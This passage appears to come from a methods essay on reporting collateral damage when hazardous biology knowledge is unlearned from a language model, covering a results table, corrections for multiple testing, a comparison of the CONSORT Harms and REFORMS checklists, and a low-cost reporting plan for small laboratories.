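| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous biology (target) | 1,000 | 65.0 → 29.0 | 36.0 (32.3 to 39.7) | At least 30 | Reached | Toxins, only 24.0 |
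| MMLU | 14,042 | 64.0 → 63.2 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | 2 | Within | Virology, 10.2 |
| Written maths | 1,319 | 78.0 → 77.1 | 0.9 (−0.6 to 2.4) | 3 | Within | Longest problems, 2.0 |
| Instruction following | 500 | 72.0 → 69.4 | 2.6 (−0.2 to 5.4) | 3 | Unsettled | Length limits, 6.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 1,000 | 97.0 → 96.2 | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.8) | 2 | Within | Medical requests, 4.0 |
| Harmful requests refused | 500 | 92.0 → 91.0 | 1.0 (−0.8 to 2.8) | 3 | Within | Fraud, 3.0 |
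| False claims resisted | 1,000 | 70.0 → 70.6 | −0.6 (−2.7 to 1.5) | 3 | Within | Health claims, 2.0 |
| Readable replies | 3,000 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.3) | 0.5 | Within | Biology prompts, 1.0 |
| Textbook virology | 400 | 61.0 → 49.0 | 12.0 (7.4 to 16.6) | 5 | Exceeded | Coronaviruses, 22.5 |
| After a hazardous question | 400 | 60.0 → 51.5 | 8.5 (3.9 to 13.1) | 5 | Unsettled | Biology questions, 14.0 |
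| Same words, other contexts | 400 | 82.0 → 80.0 | 2.0 (−0.9 to 4.9) | 5 | Within | Computer viruses, 7.5 |

The average loss is 0.8 points on the seven common outcomes and 7.5 points on the three near-neighbour tests. Reporting only the first figure would make the results look excellent. The instruction-following loss isn't statistically significant, but it could exceed the 3-point margin. The loss on harmless questions that follow a hazardous one is certainly real, but the test was too small to show whether it exceeds 5 points.

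An appendix should report every subject and subgroup with its own interval, the grey-zone score, and the log of the outside search. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) strongly advises against using frequency thresholds to decide which harms to list in trials, and the same advice suits a table of 57 subjects. The abstract should state the worst result in plain terms, such as "the model lost 12 points on textbook virology". Patient representatives told Junqueira and colleagues that even the phrase "side effect" downplays harms.

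Below the table, the team lists its departures from the plan and says what it knew at the time:

- It replaced the model that judges refusals, because the provider withdrew the planned one. It did this before seeing any final results.
- It planned a test in Hindi but did not report it, because the two translators disagreed about too many answers. The raw answers are in the online files.
- It added a test on storing vaccines after the outside searchers found failures there. This test is exploratory.

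### Forty chances of a false alarm

More tests find more damage, but they also produce more false alarms. If a model has lost nothing and a team runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

and on average there will be two. Tests on one model are rarely independent, so the real chance will differ, but a team that checks every subject should expect some alarming numbers.

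The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 must reach p < 0.00125. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but a test that would have detected a real loss 80% of the time now detects it only about a third of the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* explains that it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/40, and counts the k smallest as significant. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0031, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. All five are significant without a correction, the first three are with Benjamini–Hochberg, and only the first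 is with Bonferroni.

Medical authorities disagree about whether to adjust tests of harm for multiple comparisons. An international guideline describes adjustment as useful, while a European Medicines Agency document describes it as counterproductive when the tests are used only to flag problems (Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues, 2024, *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*). The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires no adjustment for harms and accepts a false-alarm rate above 5%, according to *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*.

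The journal's policy is the better one to follow for side effects. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes every loss harder to establish, which helps authors who want to claim that their model is intact. An author could hide the damage to virology by adding 39 irrelevant tests and correcting for all of them.

It is better to treat harms differently depending on when the team named them. The ten side-effect outcomes in the table are prespecified, and each has a margin. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* describes a similar non-inferiority approach for prespecified harms in trials. A claim that the model passes all ten tests needs no correction for multiple testing, because adding tests only makes it harder to pass them all. The risk is that an undamaged model will fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all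 ten only 11% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about twice as many questions per test. The team can also avoid the problem by giving a separate verdict for each outcome, as the table does.

Everything else is exploratory, including the scores for single subjects and whatever the outside searchers find. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating unplanned harms in trials as signals, which investigators flag for further study without drawing firm conclusions. A single trial can produce several hundred of them. In the framework the paper describes, experts examine rare, spontaneous events individually. A case where a model answers one question by repeating a single word deserves the same individual examination, whatever the p-value.

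The unlearning team can follow up a signal the same afternoon by writing new questions and testing both models on them, whereas a drug company may need another trial. If the team retests every result that was significant at the 5% level, using the same threshold, an average of about 0.1 false alarms will remain from 40 tests. A real loss that each test has an 80% chance of detecting will be detected in both tests 64% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a Bonferroni correction. The paper should report all the retested signals, including those that disappeared.

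### What the existing checklists cover

The items in trial guidance and in the REFORMS checklist for machine learning overlap less than one might expect. The last column uses the numbering of Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, in *REFORMS checklist template*:

| Part of the paper | CONSORT Harms 2022 | REFORMS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary, and the uses the claim covers | 2b | 1a, 1b |
| Definition of each outcome | 6a | 7a |
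| Outside search and how it selected failures | 6c | No close match |
| Tuning, and separation of the final test | No close match | 5c–5e, 6a, 6b |
| Number of questions, and answers left out | 16 | 3e, 4a |
| Loss and interval for each outcome | 17a | 7b |
| Tests that found no failures | 17c | No close match |
| Subgroups, marked as planned or exploratory | 18 | No close match |
| Planned outcomes missing from the paper | 17a2 | No close match |
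| Changes to the outcomes, with reasons | 6b | No close match |
| Limits of the evidence | 20 | 8a, 8b |
| Data, code and further results | 24 | 2a–2e |

A team that filled in only REFORMS or only CONSORT Harms would leave a serious gap. REFORMS is strong on tuning and on leaks between training and test data, which have no real equivalent in a drug trial, but it has little on outcomes that authors dropped or changed. CONSORT Harms is strong on dropped or changed outcomes but has little on tuning and leaks. Neither list has an item for the margin, though the main trial checklist, CONSORT (2025), requires authors to say whether they designed the trial to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority.

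Kapoor and colleagues think parts of REFORMS could also help papers that develop methods, especially when people use benchmark results to decide where to apply a method. They point out that an older checklist, which authors submitted with NeurIPS papers in 2020, didn't ask what population or range of cases a claim covers. A paper that claims a model is "otherwise intact" badly needs to state this.

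Publishing a checklist changes little by itself. Junqueira and colleagues drew on 13 reviews covering 522 trials. Compliance with the 2004 harms items ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting had improved only slightly since the items appeared. Conferences would have to require the table and have a reviewer compare it with the plan.

### Where models differ from patients

A clinical trial compares different people, so investigators randomise them to make the groups alike. A team testing an unlearning method can give the model the same question before and after the change, and no participants drop out, forget symptoms or recover on their own. This makes it much easier to establish what caused a drop in performance for one pair of models. One pair doesn't show that the method always has that effect, so the team should repeat the unlearning with at least two more random seeds and report the spread.

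Cheap repetition also makes selective reporting easier, as Vaccaro warns, because AI experiments lack the recruitment costs and ethical review that limit human studies.

Outsiders can check results much more easily for open models than for drugs. Reanalysing Study 329 required the company's records, but anyone with suitable hardware can download the open weights of the original and unlearned models and run a test that the paper left out. This is a strong reason to release the unlearned model, along with its answers to every question. If a model is closed, only the developer can arrange this access.

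The most serious difference is that core outcomes in medicine are often things patients care about directly, such as pain or survival, whereas MMLU is only a surrogate. A treatment designed to improve core outcomes is therefore doing what it should, but MMLU will become a worse surrogate once a common set requires every paper to report it and researchers tune their methods to protect their scores. Researchers can also retune a method in days, while a company can't redesign a drug after every disappointing trial.

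The common set should therefore keep measuring the same things, such as written maths, but with regularly replaced questions. An independent group could keep the questions private until it replaces them, then publish them. Changing the questions would make scores from different years harder to compare, unless the group also ran a few older models on each new version. Nobody has tested whether this approach would stop the common set from becoming a training target.

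### The cost, and a version for a small laboratory

All this might take a small laboratory longer than inventing the method, mostly because of the people it needs. Two experts draw the boundary, two outsiders search for damage, and someone writes and guards the questions. The computing is manageable. The table needs about 47,000 answers from the two models, most of them to multiple-choice questions, and Gringras analysed more than 60,000 responses for a single-author paper. *PreUnlearn*'s predictions might eventually help a team choose its neighbours, but its designers don't intend them to replace the final evaluation.

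Much of that work needs doing only once. If one group published a labelled boundary for virology and kept a private test to match, every later paper on hazardous biology could use them. Until then, a laboratory with one graduate student and one graphics card could manage the following:

1. Before the final run, post a dated page that names the tests, the margins and the knowledge the model should keep.
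2. Report MMLU by subject. This costs nothing extra, because the software has already marked every question.
3. Add one test with written answers and one near-neighbour test of about 400 questions. Use half of the near-neighbour questions for tuning and keep the other half for the end.
4. Ask a colleague from another project to spend an afternoon trying to find damage, and publish the log.
5. Print every result with its interval, put the worst one in the abstract, and list any changes to the plan.
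6. Release the weights and the answers.

With only 200 near-neighbour questions left for the final test, the laboratory would need a margin of about 7 points instead of 5 to have the same chance of passing an undamaged model. It should use the wider margin and report that it did. If it has the resources for only the first two steps, it can still publish, but it should report an upper bound on the points the model lost on MMLU and state that it did not test written answers or nearby topics.
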